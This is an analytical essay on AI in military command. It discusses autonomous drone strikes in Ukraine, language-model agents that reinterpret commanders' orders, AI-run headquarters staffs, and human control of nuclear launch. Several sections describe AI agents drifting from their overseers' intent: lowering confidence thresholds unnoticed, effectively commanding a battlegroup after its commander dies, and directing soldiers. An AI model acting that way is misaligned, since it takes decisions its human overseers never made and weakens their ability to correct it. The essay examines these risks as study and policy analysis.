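The last row is the only one in which human judgment stops at the launch. In that test, ten drones reportedly cut their links and searched for targets near Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. People who later flew drones over the area found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is accurate, the test would fail this view's standard as well, because nobody had limited the type of target.

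Accounts of Ukraine's rule differ. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which seems to forbid the self-guided approach that Ukrainian drones routinely use. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages. This version fits the practice better. Neither account gives the verifier's rank, and UNITED24 Media adds that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons.

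Current practice therefore does little to support the idea that a colonel's order is enough. Supporters can reply that current practice reflects immature software and will change. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year. A Ukrainian official told AP in April that the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy".

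### The river order as a set of bounds

Suppose the colonel at the river gives a machine-run battalion its orders at eight in the evening. The colonel wants this order to be the decisive judgment, and "Keep the column on the far bank" is too loose for that, so the colonel writes explicit limits.

| Bound | The colonel's order | What software needs to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Bridging vehicles, and tanks that have entered the water | Reliable recognition of vehicles at night |
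| Area | The river and the far bank, but nothing within 500 metres of the border | The drone's position |
| Duration | Until six in the morning | A clock |
| Quantity | Thirty strikes, then ask | A count that all the drones share |
| Stopping | Spare crews who surrender and vehicles that turn back | Some grasp of what people are doing |

The order is careful, but the drones could follow it perfectly and still do something the colonel would never have approved. At two in the morning, families fleeing a shelled village join the column. Their cars mix with the military vehicles, and people without cars climb onto the bridging trucks. The trucks still meet the order's conditions on type, area and time. But the colonel weighed the military gain against the likely harm to civilians six hours earlier, before any civilians had joined the column.

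The colonel could have added a ban on strikes within a hundred metres of any civilian. The drones would then have to recognise civilians in the dark, and even if they did, the whole column might cross behind the refugees and defeat the purpose of the mission. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how many people are there and how much the crossing matters that night. Nobody can sensibly decide this in advance, at eight in the evening. A human captain who saw the families could hold fire and call the colonel.

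Shortening the time an order stays in force would help more than adding exceptions to it. If the nearest village is ten kilometres away, people on foot need about two hours to reach the crossing and people in cars perhaps fifteen minutes. A ten-minute order, given after a reconnaissance flight has found the area empty, would probably expire before anyone arrived. If the order lasted all night, almost anyone in the region could arrive while it was in force. The case for keeping human judgment with the commander who sets the mission is therefore strong for short tasks in empty places, but weak for the long, unattended missions that would save the most staff.

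### Agents that interpret the order

The bounds also depend on the software treating them as the colonel meant. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, doubts that agents built on large language models will do this. Davidovic argues that four features make these agents useful in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and also displace human judgment.

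- **Initiative.** The agent decides when to send another sensor, when it knows enough and when to consult a person.
- **Interpretation.** It makes sense of conflicting reports, and people may be unable to tell how it did so.
- **Goal-directedness.** It breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them as events change, so it is the agent that works out what the commander wanted.
- **Memory.** It changes its behaviour in light of past events, so it may treat two situations differently although they look the same to the commander.

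In one of her examples, an agent remembers that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, so the next time it is willing to proceed at a lower level of confidence. At the river, such an agent could treat a doubtful truck as a target. The colonel never chose that level of confidence and might not know it had changed.

Davidovic's modest test is that human judgment must form a key part of an ordinary explanation, and of the justification, of what happened. If the explanation of why a drone struck a particular truck consists mostly of what the agent detected, inferred and prioritized, the colonel's judgment fails the test. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step and that some human judgment may come before deployment, but she thinks these agents put too much distance between the human decision and the outcome.

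The objection also applies to when the colonel wrote the order. The objection's main examples are data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture, and battle management. In its analogy, a commander who relies on an agent's picture is like a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out the alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake. A colonel who drew the drones' area around a riverbank that an agent had wrongly marked as empty would be in much the same position.

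Part of this argument is a forecast. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, the Anduril command platform she uses as her main example, is built around a language model. She treats the orchestrator prize as a sign that such systems are coming, since controlling many vehicles in plain language probably requires a language model.

### Bounds that a model cannot reinterpret

Engineers can reply that a separate, simple program could enforce the bounds instead of the language model. It could refuse to arm a weapon near the border or after six in the morning, whatever the agent had concluded. Davidovic warns that a language model may interpret even explicit rules about when to consult a person. This problem is serious if the model applies the rules, but much less so if another program controls the arming switch. She recommends something similar, including guardrails and parts of the control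 software that no language model interprets.

This works well for position and time. It works less well for the type of target, because the separate program still depends on software that recognises trucks, and it hardly works for surrender. Even a simple count can fail if drones lose contact with one another. Forty drones could then exceed a joint limit of thirty strikes unless engineers have given each drone its own share.

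The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) distinguishes swarms by how they combine their members' readings. In some, each drone must meet its own threshold before it attacks. Others succeed when enough members get through, and others follow a leader. If the enemy deceives the leader, every follower inherits the error. Designers fix these arrangements long before a colonel writes an order, so the article recommends that, before any flight, legal reviewers establish where a human exercises judgment in each mode of operation.

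Hard limits can explain why no drone struck across the border, because the colonel drew a line and the software enforced it. Whether the colonel's order also explains the choice of a particular truck depends on how narrow it was. An order to destroy bridging trucks at one crossing within the next ten minutes accounts for most of what follows. If the order was to keep the column on the far bank by any lawful means, the agent's own choices explain why that truck was struck. Davidovic's objection is therefore much stronger against broad orders than against narrow ones. But a narrow order is close to the command by plan of 2017, and gives up much of the flexibility that made command by intent attractive.

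Another reply is that human subordinates also interpret orders. A good captain takes the initiative, makes sense of conflicting reports, divides the task and remembers the last ambush. If this were enough to displace a colonel's judgment, mission command would have done so long ago, so interpretation alone can't be the problem. But when a captain interprets an order, the captain's own judgment is part of the explanation of the strike. Commanders never approved every shot, but a soldier nearly always aimed it. Mines are the exception, and most states have renounced anti-personnel mines. The long history of delegation therefore supports trusting people to interpret a commander's intent, but it leaves open whether machines deserve the same trust.

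### What makes a subordinate trustworthy

Jensen and Kwon set out the Army's definition of mission command, which rests on qualities including competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Machines can show some of these qualities better than others.

Competence is the easiest to examine, since an army can test software in many more situations than it could test a captain, including a thousand simulated nights with refugees on the road. From the results, a colonel would learn more about the software than most colonels know about a new subordinate. The results would be less reliable for an agent with the kind of memory Davidovic describes, because by the time it reaches the river it may no longer behave as it did in the tests.

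Shared understanding is harder to establish with an orchestrator. Grant could check Sherman's understanding by asking for his plan, and an orchestrator can also present its plan before launch. Jensen and Kwon imagine that it would add an estimate of the chance of success and of how well the means fit the ends. This would expose a crude misreading, such as defending the wrong crossing, but it would not show what the software would do about the refugees unless somebody thought to ask. The colonel can usually assume a captain's answer because they share years of training and ordinary ideas about families on a road.

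Disciplined initiative means acting without orders when the purpose requires it, and stopping to ask when the stakes exceed one's authority. Engineers can write rules for when software should ask in situations they foresee, but a subordinate also has to recognize situations nobody foresaw, which is when the colonel most needs help. A captain also expects to answer for the strike, which gives the captain a reason to hesitate that software lacks.

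A commander can also trust a subordinate only partly, because radio allows corrections during the fight. Kupriienko told an interviewer that an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". Kryzhanivska reports that he therefore wants designers to prepare the software for a wide range of failures. If he is right about intervention, the colonel must trust the swarm completely before launch or not send it. For an overnight defence of the river, a cautious colonel would keep a captain awake with the power to suspend the order. The colonel would also choose drones that stop attacking when they lose contact with that captain, although the enemy could then halt the defence by jamming the link.

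## The case for automating the staff and keeping the commanders

Some officers and researchers think machines should take over staff work and leave command to humans. The headquarters above a company employ hundreds of people, most of whom command nobody. Every headquarters from the battalion upwards would keep a human commander but have a much smaller staff. Little would change in the company, where one captain watches over the drones and has no real staff to replace.

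### Slow headquarters that are easy to find

*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that Napoleon would recognise the staff of a modern army, which still divides its work into sections such as intelligence, operations and supply. Armies added people to these sections as war spread into the air, space and computer networks, and each addition made coordination harder. Jensen and Strohmeyer think large staffs now try to manage the execution of plans as well as write them, although mission command leaves execution to subordinates.

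A large headquarters is also easier to hit. Defense One illustrated Jensen's article with an image of the electronic emissions of an American brigade training at Fort Irwin, California, in which the command posts show up bright red. Jensen points to the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine, where static Russian headquarters became targets.

Fewer officers would need fewer tents, vehicles and radios, but agents need computers, electricity and data. Jensen and Strohmeyer want the Pentagon to build much more classified computing power, some of it close to the fighting so that agents keep working when an enemy cuts communications. A headquarters with only six officers may still be easy to find if it needs a truck full of servers.

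Writing plans also takes up only a small part of a big staff, fourteen posts in the large division staffs that Harrell described. Software that only drafted plans could not shrink such a headquarters much. Most of the cuts would have to come from the officers who merge reports, track supplies and coordinate the current fight.

### Three staffs built around agents

Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three staff designs, each loosely based on a sociologist's work. The Networked Staff draws on Bruno Latour, the Relational Staff on Harrison White, and the Adaptive Staff on Andrew Abbott.

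| Design | What the agents do | What the people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each handles one function, such as intelligence or artillery, and passes its results to the others | A small team in each section reviews its agent's work | The plan suffers if the links between agents break |
| Relational | Several complete teams of agents write competing plans | The commander, or a few senior officers, compare the plans and set new tasks | Everything depends on the knowledge and survival of very few people |
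| Adaptive | Planning agents draft, and operations agents keep correcting the draft as conditions change | A small staff questions the planning agents and steers the revisions | Constant revision can delay decisions or pull units in different directions |

The paper illustrates the designs with a commander who has to defend a piece of ground. In a Networked Staff, a few intelligence officers and their agent work out what the enemy may do. The artillery agent uses that result to pick areas to watch for targets, checks the stock of munitions and drafts the fire plan. The commander of a Relational Staff would instead ask one team of agents for a defence that funnels the enemy into artillery fire, and another for an attack that hits the enemy first. Each team runs a whole planning cycle in seconds.

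With an Adaptive Staff, the commander asks for a defence along a ridgeline and a river. The officers add historical cases and tactics, and the planning agent suggests courses of action. Operations agents then adjust these for supplies, unit readiness and the enemy's likely approaches, and keep adjusting them during the battle.

The Relational Staff needs the fewest people and the Networked Staff the most, which affects who can catch a mistake. If a plan uses shells the brigade doesn't have, a Networked Staff still has an artillery officer who can notice, but the commander of a Relational Staff sees finished plans and has to spot the error alone.

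### How the Adaptive Staff won

To compare the designs, the CSIS team assembled more than 200 texts on the sociologists, the history of staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same prompts. The models described each staff's strengths and weaknesses and assessed how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a wave of precision strikes and an amphibious landing. Three workshops, each with about ten experienced officers, discussed the results in winter 2024. The models also scored the staffs, and Jensen and Strohmeyer published these averages:

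| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Precision strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Published overall average | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Relational Staff scored highest in the landing scenario, although the paper's summary says the Adaptive Staff scored highest in every scenario, and Jensen repeated that claim in Defense One. The paper also gives the Adaptive Staff an overall average of 4.39, but its three campaign scores average 4.23, which is still the highest of the three designs. The averages for the other two designs match their campaign scores.

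A more serious problem is that the scores do not measure actual planning. Language models produced them by reading descriptions of staffs run by language models. With 90 scores for each design, a statistical test can show that the models rated one higher fairly consistently, but not that it would plan better in a war. The models did not score a conventional staff, so the comparison is no evidence that any of the three designs would outperform the officers it is meant to replace. The paper calls its results illustrative, and its first recommendation is a long campaign of experiments.

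They prefer the Adaptive Staff overall because it adjusts faster. But at the start of a blockade, when the rules are unclear and the political stakes are high, they think the people at the centre of a Relational Staff could exercise discretion that the Adaptive Staff may lack. Their example is the restraint Soviet submarine commanders showed in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI, paid for the study. Strohmeyer used to run experiments for that office and was director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, a company that sells planning agents to the military. The team did its research on Scale AI's platform, Donovan. In May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a contract five times the size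 of its previous one. The buyer and the seller both had an interest in the study's remedy, though headquarters may be as bloated as Jensen and Strohmeyer think. They recommend evaluation by people outside the department.

### What American commands are using

Thunderforge is the first large American planner of this kind. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that the Defense Innovation Unit had awarded Scale AI the prototype contract, with software from Anduril and Microsoft, and that the Indo-Pacific and European Commands would be the first users. It is meant to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments (Defense One, 2025). Its agents also run simulated wargames and refine courses of action, according to MeriTalk. Thunderforge therefore started near the top of the chain of command, where staffs are largest and usually have the most time to check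 a plan.

Both commands were using Thunderforge by October 2026, according to the news summary *Media Monitor* (2026). It also relays a claim that, in a test by an unnamed research organisation, planning teams with AI finished their mission analysis 36 percent faster and produced work at least as good as that of control groups. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, presents the figure as a 36 percent cut in planning time. The reported test does not support that broader claim, because mission analysis is only an early step in planning.

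The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners. Its agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. According to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders stay in charge of every decision. MeriTalk reports that the agents will support operational planning and predictive targeting under human supervision.

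This limit keeps Agent Network within decision support, which Directive 3000.09 mostly doesn't regulate. But the agents influence what commanders decide, because they choose which developments to flag and which options to show. A commander who receives three options in seconds doesn't automatically learn what the agents discarded. Supervising the agents may also be difficult. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*) that staff across the department can build their own agents, that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

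Further down the chain, the Army is developing a system called Next Generation Command and Control to combine data that staff sections now keep in separate programs. A machine planner needs this combined data because it can't weigh supplies against enemy movements if it has data on only one of them. The Army is also testing machine planners for its headquarters. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes trials at Fort Irwin of COA-GPT, experimental software that helps soldiers plan together in real time.

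American commanders have already used machine-generated options in war. During the war in Iran, the Maven system combined with Claude suggested hundreds of targets and gave their locations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, which cites the Washington Post. So far, these tools mostly assist staffs rather than replacing them. The Agent Network announcement promises faster options but does not mention smaller headquarters.

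### An agent that outlives its commander

An article on The Cove describes a hypothetical agent at a lower level, in a battlegroup, a mixed force of about 600 to 1,200 soldiers whose commander has a staff of ten to fifteen. The agent, called "Niner+" after the radio call sign of a battlegroup commander, has trained beside one officer for years. It checks the officer's draft intent against the orders from above, wargames each course of action tens of thousands of times and plays the enemy. It also learns to recognise when the commander is tired, rash or overlooking supplies.

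The article acknowledges practical problems with relying on the agent. Commanders fight from the front, where there is little power for computers and a data link may reveal their position. A commander who relies on the agent might stay in the headquarters instead, out of sight of the soldiers.

The human staff might also lose influence without anyone intending it. Suppose Niner+ and the intelligence officer disagree about what the enemy will do. The commander may have known the officer, a young captain, for only a few weeks, but has worked with the agent for years and will probably trust it more. Over time, the commander could come to make decisions with the agent and rarely consult the officers who remain on the staff.

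The last problem arises if the commander is killed. The next officer in line takes over a battlegroup whose agent holds knowledge of the plan, the enemy and how the dead commander thought. The new commander can switch the agent off and lose that knowledge in the middle of a battle, or keep it on and perhaps defer to it. If the new commander defers, the agent would in effect command the battlegroup, although the army meant it only to advise. A human chief of staff can also dominate a new commander, but the army can put that officer in charge and hold them responsible.

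### When every commander chooses from a menu

Commanders have always chosen among plans that other people wrote, but the situation changes when software writes the plans at several levels. If a division, a brigade and a battalion each have planning software that offers three courses of action, their commanders' choices can produce 27 combinations, all written by software. The division commander's choice also sets the task from which the brigade's software starts planning, and the brigade commander's choice does the same for the battalion.

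Human staffs at different levels tend to make different mistakes, so an officer at the battalion may notice what the brigade missed. Three AI planners from one supplier could share a false assumption, such as that a river is too deep to ford, and pass it down the chain in three well-written orders. Jensen and Strohmeyer recognise part of this risk, warning that the way a company trains a model could shape a staff's decisions much as a skilful briefing does now. They also concede that officers learn a great deal from the painful work of planning, and could lose that education if agents did the work for them.

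The Relational Staff includes a partial remedy. Rival teams of agents can criticize one another's plans, and a commander can give each team different instructions and reference works. This should produce more varied options, but it won't necessarily expose a blind spot that every team has inherited from the same model.

The longer-term difficulty is training officers. Both the Relational and the Adaptive Staff need officers with unusually deep knowledge, who can question a plan that covers artillery, supplies and intelligence at once. Officers now gain much of that knowledge in the staff jobs that the agents would take. The first commanders with small staffs would have learned in those jobs, but their successors would need other training, perhaps years of planning by hand in exercises.

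### People under machine direction

*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) argues that machines are more likely to end up directing people than the other way around. The centaur, with a human head on a horse's body, is the analyst Paul Scharre's image for a team in which people lead and machines extend what they can do. The minotaur, with a bull's head on a human body, represents a team in which software does the thinking and people do the physical work.

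The argument starts from the observation that AI has advanced faster at mental tasks than robots have at handling objects or crossing mud, rubble and forest. Drones partly avoid this problem because the air has few obstacles, but armies still need people to load guns, dig defences and clear buildings. The officer who chooses the target is therefore easier to replace than the soldiers who carry the shells. In Amazon's warehouses, software already assigns workers the items to fetch and directs them to the right location.

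Formal authority could stay with people throughout this change. A soldier's headset offers advice, which is usually right because the software draws on more sensors than the soldier can. Anyone who overrides it puts comrades at risk and may have to explain why. Sparrow and Henschke expect such advice to eventually carry the force of orders. The same could happen to a colonel with a machine staff, who would sign orders sending a thousand soldiers to carry out a plan that no person devised.

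Sparrow and Henschke take seriously the moral case for minotaurs, in which machines command humans. Better coordination could prevent soldiers from shooting their own side, and an army with a just cause has reason to want to win. They also consider the Kantian objection that a machine cannot respect people as ends in themselves, and the republican objection that nobody is free under a power that cannot give reasons. Human generals also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, so neither objection clearly separates machines from generals. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with giving a machine that authority, but they note that if machines may not tell people what to do, it is hard to see why machines may kill them.

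Chinese researchers have gone furthest in simulation. A team led by Jia Chenxing at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang built a "virtual commander" that imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought and even flaws. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, it holds supreme command in large computer wargames but is strictly confined to a laboratory.

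Later reports describe more Chinese command software but no real unit under a virtual commander. Defense One (2025) mentions a Chinese command-and-control system with AI and an "AI-Enabled Synthetic Brigade" of vehicles, drones and electronic warfare tools, both shown at a display. Chinese military writing still reserves final authority for people. War on the Rocks cites a 2025 article arguing that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. It also reports that China's defence ministry announced in January 2026 that the last two men at the top of the armed forces with substantial operational experience were under investigation. Losing experienced commanders could make a machine adviser more attractive, regardless of doctrine.

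### Trust and ownership

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, object that this plan misunderstands what a staff contributes. They distinguish the science of control, such as tracking units and calculating supplies, from the art of command, which depends on judgment and on knowing one's soldiers. AI can help with control, but mission command rests on trust, which depends partly on staff officers treating the commander's problem as their own. Good officers do this because soldiers' lives depend on their recommendations, whereas software has no stake in the result.

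They also claim that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. This part of the objection is quickly becoming outdated, because their evidence comes from War College games in the summer of 2025, which used GPT-4o. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that in early 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all passed the college's oral examination, in which professors question senior officers on strategy. The point about ownership still holds, since a better model would have no more at stake than a worse one.

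Supporters of smaller staffs can reply that mission command depends mainly on trust between commanders, and that cutting staff leaves every commander in place. A colonel would still know the battalion commander personally and could still ask for the subordinate's plan. The colonel would not need to trust the software in the same way, only to check its work. Matei and Reed add that AI could strengthen mission command by condensing reports on their way up and making guidance short and usable on its way down. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) shifts the question from whether a model is reliable by itself to how well people and software think together, which an army could examine in exercises.

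The reply works better against the charge of lost trust than against that of lost ownership. When fifty officers prepare a plan, one of them has counted the bridging vehicles and will be embarrassed if the count is wrong. When five officers and a planner prepare it, the colonel owns nearly everything but has checked very little of it. Wilcox and Metcalf's remedy could work with a small staff, though perhaps not a tiny one. They want a person to present the plan and answer for it, and officers to stop using the software whenever they no longer understand what it has produced.

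Jensen has worried about this himself. C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019) reports that he called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether it could be reconciled with moving choices from individuals to algorithms. The U.S. Army still treats the matter as open. US Army Transformation and Training Command's *Mission Command* lists the risks AI brings to trust between senior and subordinate commanders among its research questions.

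### The colonel's smaller headquarters

In the river example, automating the staff leaves the colonel, the battalion commander and the captain in place. The captain can still hold fire when refugees climb onto the bridging trucks, and the battalion commander can still pass on the limit about the neutral border. The two approaches that rely on human judgment at a single level, either at the drone's controls or in the colonel's order, leave fewer people who could notice a problem.

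Faster planning could also give these people more time. Suppose the enemy column will arrive in 24 hours, and each level follows the Army's custom of using a third of the time it receives. The brigade plans for eight hours, the battalion for a little over five, and the captain for about three and a half. If software lets the brigade finish in two hours, the captain gets nearly five hours to plan.

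The captain keeps that gain only if the colonel leaves the plan alone. Jensen and Strohmeyer describe an Adaptive Staff in which no decision is ever final. If the brigade's agents changed the plan every half hour, the battalion and the company would have to keep starting again. The colonel would need to freeze the plan at a set time and then allow only changes important enough to justify the disruption.

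The choice of crossing shows what a smaller staff might miss. The planner offers a defence at the bridge, a defence at the ford, or a force split between them. It recommends the ford because the ground there would slow the column most, and it treats the neutral border as a line that no shell may cross. An intelligence officer who had studied the district might know that families come over the border to fish there. That officer could propose asking the neutral government to keep people away before the brigade moves south. The colonel is free to order this, but somebody has to think of it first because it isn't among the planner's options.

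The headquarters should therefore probably keep an intelligence officer, a legal adviser and a few others whose job includes proposing what the planner left out. Article 57 is another reason to keep them, because without them the colonel would have to carry out the planners' legal duties alone. An army could test how small the staff can be by holding an exercise in which the remaining officers present the plan with the screens switched off. If none of them can explain why the brigade is not defending the bridge, the staff is too small.

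## The case for placing human judgment by consequence and not by rank

The decisions at the river differ greatly in their consequences. If a drone searches the wrong field, the brigade can send it somewhere else, but a shell that lands in the neutral country could widen the war. Some researchers therefore think no single level of command is the right place for human judgment. In their view, a person should make any decision that is irreversible, politically significant or outside the conditions the plan assumed, and machines can handle the rest. That person should be at whichever level has the knowledge and authority to decide, which may be a drone team for one decision and a division for another.

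Every lethal strike is literally irreversible, because nobody can undo a death. If that were the test, the view would amount to demanding a human decision in every attack. Its supporters need a narrower test that also takes into account who else might die, the political consequences, and whether a person has recently approved the same kind of strike in the same conditions. The results would then depend heavily on who sets the thresholds.

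### Compulsory checkpoints

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the U.S. National Defense University, proposed a model along these lines in April 2026. In it, people have a different job at each of five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Interpret and check its outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Question its assumptions and logic |
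| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Intervene at fixed points and hold enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within defined missions | Build in ethical limits and settle accountability beforehand |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself in complex surroundings | Validate it before use and limit it through doctrine |

As the levels rise, human judgment moves away from the moment of action and into design and policy. To counter this, the model requires human checkpoints at defined "escalation thresholds", outputs that people can inspect, and decision logs they can audit. Commanders would also adjust autonomy to the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more machine freedom when time is short.

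Annett and Giordano do not set a threshold or name the echelon that must answer at a checkpoint. They also give no rule for missions that are both risky and urgent, which are the hardest cases. They count "upstream design authority" as meaningful involvement, so an engineer's choices from years earlier might qualify. An army that adopted the model would have to decide what triggers each checkpoint, who answers, and what the machines do if nobody answers in time. It could record these decisions in a chart like the Defense Science Board's, which divides functions between people and computers.

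### Approval by expected civilian deaths

Armed forces already reserve some decisions for senior leaders because of their consequences. A 1975 executive order by President Gerald Ford requires American forces to get the president's approval before using riot-control agents in war. Britain's undertaking on dams and nuclear power stations similarly requires a high level of command to authorize attacks on them, no matter who is closest to the target.

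The American rules for the air war against Islamic State included a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", which BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* defines as the number of civilian casualties an operation could risk without approval from senior leaders. Above that number, according to Defense Daily, the strike commander had to appeal to a higher authority, who could be the commander of the air operations centre, the combatant commander, the defence secretary or even the president. When the cutoff was zero, the strike commander had to appeal if any civilian casualty was expected. A military report found that a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, had broken a cutoff of zero.

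The cutoff varied with the war, the place and the value of the target. In Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), a former officer said it had reached 26 for some targets in Iraq from 2007 and was nine in Afghanistan in 2010. By early 2016 it was ten in several areas of Iraq and Syria. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last only a few hours. Identical strikes on the same street might therefore need approval from different people on different days.

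Approval authority also moved to lower-ranking officers. Until late 2015, the commander of Central Command, based in Florida, decided how much risk to civilians was acceptable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that this authority then moved to the commander of the task force fighting the war or his deputy. An even lower-ranking officer could approve some strikes if fewer civilians were at risk. The coalition's spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, explained that the more authority commanders delegate, "the more rapidly we are able to respond", according to i360Gov. In December 2016, another change let the task force's new commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, delegate approval of certain strikes further down.

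It is hard to tell whether these moves increased civilian deaths. Warren said in 2016 that the change had not led to more civilian casualties. After a building collapsed on civilians in Mosul in March 2017, The Washington Times (2017) linked the controversy to the looser approval rules, but also reported the army chief of staff's suggestion that Islamic State might have blown up the building. The Cipher Brief reported that Townsend attributed the rise in civilian casualties to fighting in the denser western half of Mosul. The rules and the battlefield had changed within a few months of each other, so simply comparing casualties before and after cannot separate their effects.

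The cutoff disappeared from American doctrine in 2018, but its history shows that an army can tie the level of approval to the stakes and keep fighting. However, people estimated the harm and decided when to call a superior, and a machine-run company would have to do both itself.

### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

Nuclear launch is the clearest case for placing human judgment by consequence. The possible harm is enormous and irreversible, so governments reserve the decision for the highest level of command. The threshold is also unusually easy to recognise, because software can tell a nuclear weapon from a conventional one without judgment.

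Governments have worded their commitments differently.

| Commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|
| Britain's defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Britain's nuclear weapons, through "human political control" |
| American, British and French working paper, August 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
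| U.S. defence act for fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" |
| Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate, which AI may not make |

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) gives the wording the two leaders agreed in Lima on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists related statements by Russia, India and Pakistan. Russia's 2026 statement mentions a level of command, referring to strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. The United States repeated its commitment in May 2026. But the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions,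 and the major ones are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

American law is also weaker than it may appear. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action, but it bans nothing outright. The Senate committee's ban would go further if Congress enacts it.

Trump and Xi may now have made a broader promise. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between them on military AI. In the Reuters account carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version sets a threshold by consequence, but only if somebody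 defines "major". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

### What a launch rule leaves out

A president decides based on what other people and machines report. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, including missile warning systems, support the president's authority over nuclear weapons. If software in one of them misclassifies a satellite launch as an attack, the president still makes the decision, but with false information and perhaps only a few minutes to consider it.

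In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired U.S. Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, thinks the launch pledges draw attention away from this problem. He worries more about false confidence than about a machine that launches missiles, which governments can fairly easily prohibit. An intelligence program outside the nuclear system may shape an assessment that later reaches the president, and nobody in the room may know that AI contributed to it. Small errors in connected systems could also reinforce one another. He wants officials to trace these influences in advance and to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear courses of action.

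The commitments treat warning and targeting software unevenly. The 2022 working paper probably covers warning, since a warning informs the decision, but human "involvement" could mean little more than a person reading a program's conclusion. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. Section 1638 supports the use of AI in early-warning networks, and Encode, which helped to develop the provision, describes this as part of the provision's purpose in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will arrive first in warning sensors and decision-support tools. The Senate committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that, according to Liang, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

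In September 1983, the Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov showed why human judgment can matter at the warning stage. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a computer warned of five incoming American missiles. He reported it as a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used far more missiles, and he was right. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, so a rule that requires human judgment only for the launch decision would let an army replace him with software. A rule based on consequence should keep a person in his post as well as the president's, because a wrong decision in either could lead to nuclear war.

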